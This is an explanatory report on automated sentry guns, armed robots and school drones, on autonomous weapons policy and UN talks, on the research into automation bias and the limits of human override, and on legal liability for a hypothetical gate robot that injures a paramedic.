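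Both accounts could be right if the company designed an automatic mode and then left it out of the guns it delivered. Outsiders can't check, because the programme is classified, and looking at a gun would not settle the matter. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked on autonomous weapons for the Defense Department, says that "a few lines of code" are enough to take the human out, according to Slashdot's *Are We Headed to a Future With Autonomous Robot Soldiers?*

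Much of what people repeat about sentry guns comes from their makers or from unnamed officials.

| Gun | Well documented | Claimed or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| SGR-A1 (South Korea) | Its sensors, voice challenge and machine gun | Whether it could fire without a person; how many guard the border; Samsung Techwin's report of use in the Panama Canal Zone |
| Super aEgis II (South Korea) | The company DoDAAM unveiled it in 2010. It finds and tracks people by itself. | That every buyer has required human confirmation before it fires; tests in the DMZ |
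| Sentry Tech (Israel) | Soldiers have operated it remotely along the Gaza fence since the late 2000s, and have killed people with it. | That operators use it mainly for warning shots; that approval to kill can take under two minutes |

DoDAAM's Super aEgis II gun can detect and fire at people up to 3 km away, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Want Robot Warriors to Decide Who Lives or Dies?* The company's engineers told the BBC in 2015 that the original version could fire automatically, but that buyers wanted safeguards in case the gun made a mistake. An operator now has to type a password to unlock the gun and then give the order to shoot.

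Those buyers had good reason to be careful, because they have installed the guns at sites in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, where their own staff may walk past and a mistake could kill one of them. An army that expects only enemies in front of the gun has less reason to ask for the same safeguard.

Israel's Sentry Tech guns require a soldier at a distant screen to fire them. They sit in pillboxes a few hundred metres apart and can cover a strip nearly 1,500 metres deep. Cameras, radar and ground sensors find a target, and the gun stays aimed at it. Soldiers have shot dozens of people with these guns. Two minutes is long enough to look carefully and consult a superior, but that time does little good if the orders treat everyone near the fence as a threat.

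A remote gun also depends on a communication link to its operator. On 7 October 2023 Hamas used small drones to knock out remote guns and communication towers along the fence. Its fighters and their allies then broke through and killed about 1,200 people. A gun that needed no operator might have kept firing after the link failed, but if it fired at everyone near the fence, it could have killed the hostages the attackers took back across the border.

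### Is everyone in the zone an enemy?

Daeseong-dong, a farming village of fewer than 200 people, lies in the southern half of the DMZ, and soldiers guard the villagers while they work in the fields. An automated gun is attractive in the DMZ because it seems to make identification unnecessary, but detecting a person's presence would be enough only if nobody but an enemy would be there.

Not every North Korean who crosses the border is hostile, either. In October 2012 a North Korean soldier got over the fences unseen and knocked on the door of a South Korean barracks to defect. A sentry gun might well have detected him, which is an argument for installing one. But he would not have known the password, and the gun could then have shot him.

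A farmer who strays from her field after dark could panic and forget the password, and a lost child may not understand that they have to answer the voice. The army could give villagers radio tags, but a tag is useless if its battery dies or its owner leaves it at home. Software could stop the weapon from firing at anyone small, which would help, but at long range a child can look much like a crouching adult.

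The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which South Korea has joined, requires soldiers to assume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt. The DMZ rule requires the opposite assumption, even when the person is a farmer or a child.

The presumption that a person is an enemy is correct for a surrendering soldier, but the law of war still forbids attacking anyone who clearly shows that he intends to surrender. A camera could recognise raised hands, but soldiers also surrender by waving a cloth or throwing down a rifle, and an attacker can fake any of these signs.

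How often the presumption is right depends on who enters the zone. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 unexpected people enter one stretch of it in a year: 12 lost South Korean soldiers, four villagers, three defectors and one infiltrator. A rule that treats them all as hostile would be right about one of the 20. In a full-scale war, most of the people entering might be attackers, and the case for the gun would be much stronger.

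### Would a machine make fewer mistakes than a frightened soldier?

Human sentries shoot harmless people too. In July 2008 a North Korean soldier killed Park Wang-ja, a South Korean tourist who had walked into a restricted area near the Mount Kumgang resort early in the morning.

Scharre points out that robots might follow the law of war better than emotional or exhausted humans. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, adds that a robot doesn't have to shoot first to protect itself. A soldier who waits to see what someone in the dark is holding may die, but an army that has a robot wait risks only a machine. Image recognition has also improved greatly since Samsung Techwin built its prototypes, so a modern sentry gun could detect a white cloth or empty hands.

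This argument is convincing only if the machine uses the extra time, and a gun that shoots a few seconds after an unanswered challenge doesn't. A remote operator is just as safe from the intruder's bullets, and can also work out that a lone man with no rifle may be a defector. So the argument supports moving soldiers away from the fence more than it supports letting the gun decide when to fire. The gun's remaining advantages are that it doesn't tire and doesn't need a working link to an operator.

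Discover's *How Does a Terminator Know When to Not Terminate?* argues that humans must decide who is a combatant and who is a civilian. It cites an October 2007 exercise in South Africa in which an automated anti-aircraft gun went out of control and killed nine soldiers. The gun seems to have malfunctioned, not mistaken the soldiers for a target, so the accident is weak evidence about whether automated weapons can tell combatants from civilians. It is better evidence that people may have no time to override a rapid-firing gun.

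Adding a human doesn't guarantee judgement, though. The Conversation argues that the person supervising such a weapon may serve only as "ethical cover" for a mechanical act. If Sentry Tech operators hardly ever decline to fire, that objection probably applies to them.

Automatic fire is much easier to justify against drones than against people, who may be surrendering or lost. Ukraine's Sky Sentinel turret, unveiled in May 2025, has shot down a Russian attack drone without human input. Its operators still have to keep crewed aircraft out of the line of fire.

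### What American policy requires

The Pentagon's main policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a human in the loop (AP, *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the quoted phrase has never had a clear definition.

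A sentry gun that chose and shot people by itself could therefore comply with the directive. Senior officials would normally have to approve it before development and again before the military fielded it. The directive exempts some supervised weapons from this review, such as those that defend a base against incoming missiles, but it doesn't exempt weapons that select people as targets. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised directive for still letting officials waive the review in some cases.

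On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest public statement of the policy.

Other documents suggest a move towards less human involvement. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The doctrine describes current practice as human in the loop, but it also describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. This is compatible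 with the doctrine because the official was describing present practice. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants in initial operation by October 2027.

The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed more specific rules. Liang reports that the committee's draft defence bill would require human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the weapon, and records of how it selected its targets. The Pentagon would also have to log failures and near misses. These rules would make it much easier to find out whether an operator's approval was a real check. Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain.

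### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that covers mines and blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026 its members agreed in Geneva to spend two more years developing an instrument on these weapons. They did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

About 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. Support is wider in the General Assembly, where in October 163 states backed a committee resolution calling for negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Some observers want to move the talks to a forum where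 no state has a veto. That could produce a treaty sooner, but probably without the countries that make many of the weapons.

UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, citing The Washington Post, reports that the American and Russian delegations had already weakened the draft by removing a requirement that a human verify any AI-selected target before a strike. They also removed language requiring the systems to operate "predictably" and "reliably".

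The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that directly target people and those whose effects nobody can predict. Banning the first kind would rule out an SGR-A1 in automatic mode, however accurate it was. It would still allow Sentry Tech, because a soldier fires it, and Sky Sentinel, because it targets drones.

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 makes a similar distinction. It prohibits mines that go off when a person steps on or approaches them, but permits those that a soldier sets off. Neither South Korea nor the United States has joined, and both have cited the defence of the Korean border as a reason. A ban on automatic sentry guns could meet the same resistance there, where the guns seem most useful.

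### Pepper spray and paintballs

A treaty under the convention would govern armed conflict, so it would not cover devices that banks or homeowners install. These devices are usually less-lethal weapons, and what happens before they are used varies widely.

| Device | What comes before force | Who decides to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Absa cash machines, 2009 | Cameras look for tampering with the card slot. | Nobody, once someone has armed the machine |
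| PaintCam, 2024 | Software separates people from animals and looks for known faces. The device gives a spoken warning. | The device, under the owner's settings |
| Axon's Taser drone, planned in 2022 | An operator watches video from the school and the drone. | The operator |
| School response drones, 2025–26 | Staff raise an alarm, and a pilot looks for the attacker through the drone's camera. | The pilot |

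Absa, a South African bank, put pepper spray in 11 cash machines to stop thieves who tampered with them. In July 2009 one of the machines sprayed three technicians during routine maintenance in Fish Hoek, near Cape Town, and paramedics treated them. The spray also drifted into the surrounding shopping centre.

The bank said the device had gone off by accident, and it is unclear whether the cameras had mistaken the technicians for thieves. That mistake would be easy to make, because a technician repairing a card slot has to handle it much as a thief does. A cheap switch that disarmed the spray whenever someone opened the machine with a key could have protected the technicians, but it would not have protected shoppers from spray aimed at a real thief.

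PaintCam Eve is a home security camera that fires paintballs or tear gas pellets. OZ-IT, a Slovenian company, advertised it in a crowdfunding campaign in April 2024. In the promotional video, the device warns an intruder before it fires. The company said that if a stranger arrives with someone the device recognises, it follows the owner's instructions.

PaintCam checks more than a spring gun does, but an unfamiliar face is very poor evidence of a burglary. Suppose ten strangers a week come to a house, including couriers and neighbours' children, and a burglar comes once every 20 years. The house would then get about 10,400 harmless strangers for each burglar. Most would leave if warned, but someone who had collapsed on the path could not.

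Paintballs can also do serious harm. A typical one weighs about 3 grams and leaves the gun at up to 90 metres a second, with about 12 joules of energy. That is close to the energy of a K5 patrol robot moving at 1 mph, but the paintball concentrates it on an area the size of a coin. Players wear masks because a paintball in the eye can blind them. Iowa bans traps that can cause serious injury, so an owner there might be committing a crime just by setting the device. Elsewhere the owner would at least have to show that the force was reasonable, which would be hard if the device had shot a courier.

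### Drones against school shooters

In May 2022 a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a primary school in Uvalde, Texas, and police waited more than an hour before they confronted him. Nine days later, Rick Smith, chief executive of the Taser maker Axon, announced a plan to put Taser drones in schools. A trained person would fly the drone and decide whether to fire. The delay at Uvalde is the best argument for the drones, because a pilot miles away can fly one up to a gunman without risking anyone's life.

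A few weeks earlier, Axon's AI ethics board had voted 8 to 4 against even a limited trial of Taser drones with police. Smith announced the school plan anyway. Within days Axon paused the project and nine of the board's 12 members resigned. They objected to the constant surveillance the plan would require and doubted that the drones would stop mass shootings. Keeping a human in the loop did not answer either objection. Taser darts also often fail to work through thick clothing.

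Campus Guardian Angel, a Texas company, has developed school drones that use pepper spray, sirens and flashing lights, and can ram an attacker. The drones sit in boxes inside the school until staff press a panic button, and pilots in Austin then fly them. Florida's legislature set aside $557,000 for a trial in three school districts.

The company aims to reach an attacker within 15 seconds and disable him within 60. At Antioch High School, the gunman fired all ten of his shots in 17 seconds, so a drone could hardly have prevented them. It would be far more useful in an attack like the one in Uvalde, which lasted more than an hour.

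Drones might also prevent some mistakes. If staff had pressed the button at Kenwood High School, a pilot could have flown one over and seen a boy with a bag of crisps before any officer drew a gun. The pilot's task is harder in a real attack, because armed staff at some Florida schools may be running towards the shots with guns in their hands. A demonstration against a known target doesn't test whether pilots can tell a defender from the attacker. Trials should include actors playing armed staff and measure how often pilots go after the wrong person.

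### Laws and pledges against arming robots

American rules on armed robots depend on where the machine operates and who owns it. Since 2018 federal law has banned flying a drone with a dangerous weapon attached without authorisation from the Federal Aviation Administration. The agency does not regulate flights inside buildings, so its rules do not cover a drone that stays in a school corridor. North Dakota banned lethal weapons on police drones in 2015, but lawmakers dropped a proposed ban on less-lethal weapons.

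A 2021 California law requires local elected officials to approve a policy for their police force's military-style equipment, including robots. When San Francisco considered its policy in 2022, Aaron Peskin, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, proposed a sentence banning the use of robots as force against anyone. The police struck it out and asked for permission to kill with robots when lives were in imminent danger and no other option was as good. They said they had no plans to mount guns on the robots but might use one to deliver explosives. Dallas police had killed a man this way in 2016 after he shot dead five officers.

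The board approved the policy by 8 votes to 3 on 29 November 2022. After protests, it reversed the decision a week later and sent the question back to a committee. A person would have controlled the robot throughout, so the dispute was about killing at a distance rather than automation. Supporters could point to Dallas, where more people might have died if officers had gone in. Opponents feared that police would use deadly force more readily once it carried no risk to them.

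A bill introduced in Massachusetts in 2023 would have banned the manufacture, sale and use of robots fitted with weapons, with exceptions for the military and for bomb disposal. It would also have applied to private owners, whom a police policy like San Francisco's does not cover. The robot maker Boston Dynamics supported the bill, but it did not pass in that session.

Boston Dynamics, the Chinese company Unitree and four other robot companies pledged in October 2022 not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. During a military exercise in Cambodia in May 2024, Chinese soldiers displayed a rifle-carrying robot dog that closely resembled a Unitree model. Unitree has said it does not sell to the military, but a buyer can resell a robot or add a gun mount without the maker's help.

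## When human override works

A person can step in before an automated security system's mistake does harm only if they know what is happening, have the authority and time to intervene, and have a control that stops everyone who is already acting. Makers of sentry guns, gun detectors and face matchers all say that human override is a safeguard.

### Four conditions

Rite Aid's staff could let a flagged customer keep shopping, but they often didn't know enough to tell when they should. A soldier operating a Sentry Tech gun has no authority to spare anyone if the orders treat everybody near the fence as a threat. A powered gate can pin a child before a stop command arrives from someone watching on camera. At Kenwood High School, the cancellation never reached the officers who responded.

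A warning can come too late to act on. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car alerted the person at the wheel to take control 0.2 seconds before the collision.

Formal authority to override a system may not be enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that using it should never damage a worker's career, which it easily can if managers judge reviewers by how many cases they clear.

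An override works only if all four of these conditions hold. If each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold only about 66% of the time.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) adds two requirements: the person must have self-control and intend to do the job properly. A reviewer who panics lacks self-control, and a guard who puts a customer on a watchlist out of spite has the wrong intentions.

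The person harmed by a mistake often knows the most about it. At Kenwood, Taki Allen knew he was holding a bag of crisps, but he had no way to cancel the alert.

### Why reviewers accept wrong alerts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. This bias can lead people to act on a wrong alert, or to do nothing about a real danger because no alert has sounded.

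People can also trust automated systems too little, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the crew of the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's computer had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its answer.

*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) reports the recent experiment closest to the conditions in a shop or a police control room. In it, 801 untrained volunteers compared pairs of faces on a tablet. Each saw three genuine matches and nine pairs of different people whom a commercial algorithm had scored as very similar. The volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches that only a loose threshold would let through, and 21% of those that would also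 pass a strict one. The false matches that pass a strict threshold are the closest lookalikes, which people also find harder to tell apart.

Strict settings produce far fewer false matches to review, although the researchers warn that reviewers catch a smaller share of them. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, a million comparisons between strangers would produce 1,000 false matches, and roughly 90 would get past a reviewer at the rates in the experiment. At one in 100,000, there would be ten false matches, and about two would get past.

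The volunteers also failed to confirm a third of the genuine matches, if "not sure" counts as a rejection. This matters where two employees must both accept a match, as in New Zealand's supermarkets. If two such volunteers judged independently, they would accept about 4% of the hardest false matches but only 45% of the genuine ones. In practice, a second reviewer will probably catch fewer false matches than this suggests, because a close lookalike tends to fool both reviewers. Trained staff should be better at both rejecting false matches and confirming genuine ones.

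The test was easier than real conditions because the photographs were of passport quality and the volunteers did not know that an algorithm had matched the faces.

Seeing a machine's wrong answer can make people much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

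Other experiments have found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made their own estimates from tissue samples before they saw an AI's advice. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%, while correct advice fixed 29 wrong ones. The 7% understates how persuasive the wrong advice was, because the 560 include cases where the advice was right. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

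Forming an opinion first may help people resist bad advice, but only if they are fairly sure of it. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed 135 people a rapid series of images marked as enemy or civilian, then asked them to recall how one image had been marked. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their answer 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. Those who changed their minds had initially been less confident. A reviewer who has a few seconds to judge a blurry picture of a possible gun is probably in a similar position.

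One remedy is for the software to withhold uncertain outputs. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians were right 62% of the time on their own and 50% of the time with inaccurate AI advice. When the software withheld its uncertain outputs, they were right 55% of the time but missed more cases of disease. They may have taken the lack of output to mean that nothing was wrong, and a guard could make the same mistake with a gun detector.

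### Effort, attitude and training

The effort needed to override a system also affects how often people do it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Half of them had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. This group rejected fewer figures, so it missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, and its overall accuracy was barely different. Similarly, if a gun detection company required reviewers to write a reason for every alert they cancelled, more false alerts might reach the police, but reviewers might dismiss fewer real guns.

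Reviewers who liked AI missed more errors than sceptics did. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of reviewers made no clear difference, though a bonus that small is weak evidence about what better pay would do. The kind of error mattered more than the reviewers' attitudes or the bonus. Reviewers caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for which figures counted.

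Training may help. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Everyone identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, but the study could not establish that their training was the reason. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part.

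*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence for bias was much weaker when experts did a task from their own job. That is encouraging for trained weapon reviewers, but less so for a shop assistant who handles an alert between customers.

### Following a robot through the smoke

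People in danger may also obey a machine they have seen fail. In 2016 Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech had a robot guide people to a meeting room, then filled the building with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot, although half had watched it guide them badly minutes earlier.

According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, participants may have known they were safe, or may have thought the experiment required them to follow the robot. The researchers found that people stopped following it only when it made mistakes during the emergency. Even then, some went where it pointed, towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

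Later work supports the main finding but doesn't settle its cause. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), from the same line of research, says that many factors remain unexplored and that a convincing fake emergency is hard to stage. Holbrook's experiment, reported in a paper that Alan Wagner of the 2016 team co-wrote, found similar deference without any smoke, in a task where nobody knew whether the robot was right. For a building that directs people during a fire or a shooting, the safest assumption is that many will go where it sends them, so the chance that they will ignore a wrong instruction is a poor safeguard.

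### Can a human reviewer make a bad system look safe?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. These policies depend on people catching an algorithm's mistakes, but most of the research he reviewed suggests that people cannot do this reliably. In London, for instance, police judged face recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate.

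He argues that officials approve systems they would otherwise reject, because the promise of a human check makes a faulty algorithm seem safe. If it causes harm, they can blame the person doing the checking. After Detroit police arrested a Black man over a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had said himself that the software was wrong 96% of the time.

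Green would keep humans involved, but he would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show by experiment that people can oversee it, and win public approval before switching it on. Although his proposal concerns governments, a shop or school could run the same experiment.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, then at the research institute Data & Society, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which a person with little control takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

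Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for a crucial water level, and operators who misread the situation shut off the remaining emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, though managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filters where the accident began. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes but objects that the blame stopped with them.

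The idea can excuse too much if it treats every employee near a machine as the machine's victim. The four conditions test how much control an employee had. A shop assistant who received only the word "PROBABLE" and a poor photograph had little real control. A guard who could see that the customer looked nothing like the picture, and still ordered her out, had plenty of control.

### The case for keeping human review

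Human reviewers have stopped many mistakes. Omnilert's staff filtered out nearly everything its software flagged in Baltimore County, and supermarket employees in New Zealand rejected about three in ten face alerts. Even Edakoth's untrained volunteers caught most of the hardest false matches. Green is right that such figures do not show that a system is fit for use, but without the reviewers, police and shop staff would have received far more false alerts.

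Reviewers are most useful when they have extra evidence, such as the short video that district staff received at Kenwood. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm, perhaps because they were better at using additional information.

People are less likely to catch unfairness when they see one case at a time. EU Policy Lab (2025) reports an experiment in which hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one. Shop staff are therefore unlikely to notice that a face matcher makes more mistakes with one ethnic group.

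An automated system should also take actions that protect people, such as unlocking the stairwell doors in the Chicago fire, without waiting for human approval. But it should usually need approval before summoning armed officers.

### Comparing designs

| Design | How it limits mistakes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Nothing happens until a person agrees. | It delays the response to a real attack, and the reviewer may dismiss a real threat. |
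| Delay with a veto | The system waits for a set time, then acts unless a person stops it. | False alerts go through when nobody is watching. |
| Stop control for the affected person | Whoever is caught can halt the machine. | An intruder can use it too. |
| Automatic expiry | An old alert lapses unless someone renews it. | A real danger may outlast the alert. |
| Acknowledged cancellation | Everyone who received the alert must confirm that it is off. | It distracts responders, and a forged cancellation could stop real help. |

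*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) uses a model of computer security alerts to estimate how human approval affects mistaken actions and missed attacks. When analysts had time to review only a small share of alerts, 12.6% of harmless events led to action and the system caught 97.1% of attacks. When they reviewed every alert, those figures fell to 0.7% and 88.5%. The system missed more attacks because analysts in the model were assumed to recognise nine real attacks in ten.

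Approval may also become a formality. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) argues that someone who routinely approves every case provides no oversight.

Delay is dangerous in a shooting. A 30-second review would have lasted longer than the attack at Antioch High School. A school can reduce this danger by warning its own staff immediately and waiting for approval only before it calls armed police. Officers would still set out 30 seconds later, which could lead to deaths in a longer attack.

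The choice between approval and a veto determines what happens when the reviewer is away. In the earlier example, a system raises 10 correct alerts and 1,000 false ones. Suppose the reviewer never sees 5% of them. A system that needs approval will fail to act on an average of 0.5 real threats, while one that acts unless vetoed will respond to about 50 false alerts. A veto is reasonable for a siren or a locked stockroom, but not for anything that could injure someone, unless a missed threat is at least 100 times worse than a wrongful response.

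A stop control lets a person who knows that the machine is wrong overrule it. To limit misuse, the control can free people without letting intruders in. A gate needs to back off only a few centimetres to release a trapped child, and an exit button inside a shop does not help a burglar outside. It does help a thief who is already inside to get away, which is why shopkeepers like delayed-exit locks with an alarm. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) gives the example of briefly interrupting an alarm system. A homeowner could use such a pause to walk past a sensor, but so could a burglar. The system should therefore notify the owner of every pause and switch itself back on.

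An expiry time on alerts would probably have helped at Kenwood, where the principal reported a 13-minute-old alert to the school's police officer. If alerts had lapsed after ten minutes, she would have had to check with the safety office first. But an attack can last longer than that, as the one in Uvalde did, so a lapsed alert should prompt a new check and should never be taken to mean that the building is safe. Watchlists can use longer limits, as the New Zealand supermarkets' lists do.

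Requiring recipients to acknowledge a cancellation shows who may have missed it. The Kenwood alert went to 15 people. If each had a 95% chance of noticing a cancellation promptly, the chance that all 15 would notice was about 46%. Contacting people repeatedly until they reply would reduce the risk that someone misses it, as would sending the alert to fewer people. Officers may have to reply while driving or searching a building, so a dispatcher should handle the replies by radio. An attacker might also force a staff member to cancel a real alert. Requiring a second person at another site to confirm the cancellation would make this harder, but it would also slow the correction of mistakes.

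### How to tell whether an override works

Laux and Ruschemeier explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to make the people overseeing those systems aware of automation bias. Green found that training reduces this bias but does not eliminate it, so awareness is a modest safeguard. The Parliament Magazine published an argument that the law should also require tests of human oversight.

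Airports already run such tests. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes software that inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of real luggage. Screeners find out at once whether they spotted the fake threat, and managers get a measure of their performance. The pictures also counteract people's known tendency to overlook threats they rarely see.

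A school or shop could plant false alerts in the same way, mixed with realistic images of actual guns or faces on a watchlist. If every test alert were false, a reviewer who cancelled everything would get a perfect score. The number of tests also matters, because a reviewer who wrongly approves one false alert in ten still has about a 4% chance of cancelling 30 in a row. Planted gun alerts must carry a code that dispatchers recognise, so that a test never sends armed officers to a school.

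A test of gun alert reviewers should record what they do as well as what they notice, because a reviewer who doubts an alert may still approve it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They objected to 44% of the errors and 10% of the correct ratings, but they often left their own ratings unchanged even when they recognised a problem.

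Managers should measure cancellation time from the alert until the last recipient acknowledges the cancellation. They should also check the slowest reply, because it can be much longer than the average. If 14 people respond within a minute and one takes 20 minutes, the average is only about two and a quarter minutes, but that one person may be the officer on the way to the school.

The share of alerts that reviewers reverse is hard to interpret. A low share could mean that the system is accurate or that reviewers approve everything, while a high share could mean careful review or inaccurate software. Reversals may also make outcomes worse. American judges often overrule algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant, and Green reports that this has raised detention rates. To check which of the reviewers' decisions were right, a second team could examine a random sample of approved and cancelled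 alerts without knowing what the reviewers decided.

An activity log can show that a reviewer opened a video and watched it for 20 seconds, but not that they looked at the student's hand. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people who were overseeing AI agents that wrote software. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They also felt about equally confident on every task, although they caught far more defects on some than on others.

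Logs are more useful for finding patterns that no single reviewer could see. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish the person who checks each output as it appears from those who monitor the whole system over weeks and can redesign it. Rite Aid had hardly any oversight of the second kind. An employee in one shop might have dismissed a few alerts for a blurry photograph, but a daily count of alerts for each photograph would have shown that the same picture was setting them off across the country.

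## Who is liable

Suppose a private hospital guards its ambulance yard with a gate robot, a motorised barrier on wheels. A camera reads the badge of anyone who approaches on foot, and the robot rolls across the entrance if the badge isn't valid. One wet night, a paramedic from an outside ambulance company runs towards the emergency department. The software misreads a digit of her badge number and matches it to a badge reported stolen. The robot pins her against a wall for 40 seconds, until a remote operator releases her. She suffers a broken pelvis and losses of $2 million.

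Five parties contributed to this invented incident.

| Party | What it did |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Built the robot to stop when it touches someone, but not to back away |
| Software supplier | Knew that misreadings rose in heavy rain and told nobody |
| Installer | Ran the robot's path close to a wall and never measured its force |
| Hospital (the deployer) | Kept the robot running after it had wrongly blocked two nurses the month before |
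| Remote operator, employed by a security firm | Was watching 12 sites, saw the message "intruder stopped", and looked at the video late |

### Negligence

To win a negligence claim in the United States, the paramedic must show that a defendant owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused her injury. Courts sometimes judge reasonable care with a formula that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A party is careless if it skips a precaution whose cost (*B*) is lower than the probability of the harm (*P*) times the size of the loss (*L*):

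*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose moving the robot's path away from the wall would have cost the installer $4,000, and the robot had a 1 in 50 chance of crushing someone during its working life, a harm valued at $2,000,000. The expected harm is $2,000,000 ÷ 50 = $40,000, ten times the cost of preventing it, so the installer was careless. Security Business expects courts to spend more time defining what care installers of AI systems owe, a question the Antioch suit also raises.

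Causation makes the claim against the remote operator harder. If the robot broke her pelvis on first contact, the operator's slow release caused only the extra pain and any further damage from the pressure. The operator can also cite the workload of 12 screens. That defence hurts the security firm, which set the workload and must normally pay for its employees' negligence anyway. A court is therefore less likely than an employer to make the operator the moral crumple zone, the person blamed for a failure they had little control over.

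### Product defect

A product can be defective because the factory made it wrongly, its design is unsafe, or its maker failed to warn about a danger. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product must pay even if it was careful. In design cases, though, most American courts ask whether a safer design was practical, which brings the test close to negligence.

The robot's failure to back away is the paramedic's best evidence of a design defect. UL 325 requires powered vehicle gates to reverse after contact, so the manufacturer could hardly argue that backing away is impractical. She also doesn't need to explain why the software misread her badge, because every badge reader makes some mistakes and this one would have caused only a short delay if the robot had been safe.

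For the same reason, the misreading alone is weak evidence against the software supplier. The supplier's failure to mention the problem with rain is much stronger evidence, because a manufacturer that knew of it could have fitted a second reader. The supplier might argue that software is a service and not a product, and American courts have disagreed on this. That argument would not help the manufacturer, because the robot is plainly a product and the software is part of it.

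### Premises liability

Whoever controls a property must take reasonable care to find and fix dangers to the people who come there on its business. The incidents in which the robot blocked two nurses gave the hospital notice that it stopped the wrong people. Those incidents did not necessarily show that the robot could crush anyone, so the hospital's lawyers would argue that the hospital knew the robot was a nuisance but not that it was dangerous. That argument would be weaker if either nurse had complained of being pushed.

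The hospital could also invoke the firefighter's rule, which in many states prevents emergency workers from suing over the danger they came to deal with. The rule probably would not help here, because the paramedic came for a patient and the robot was a separate danger.

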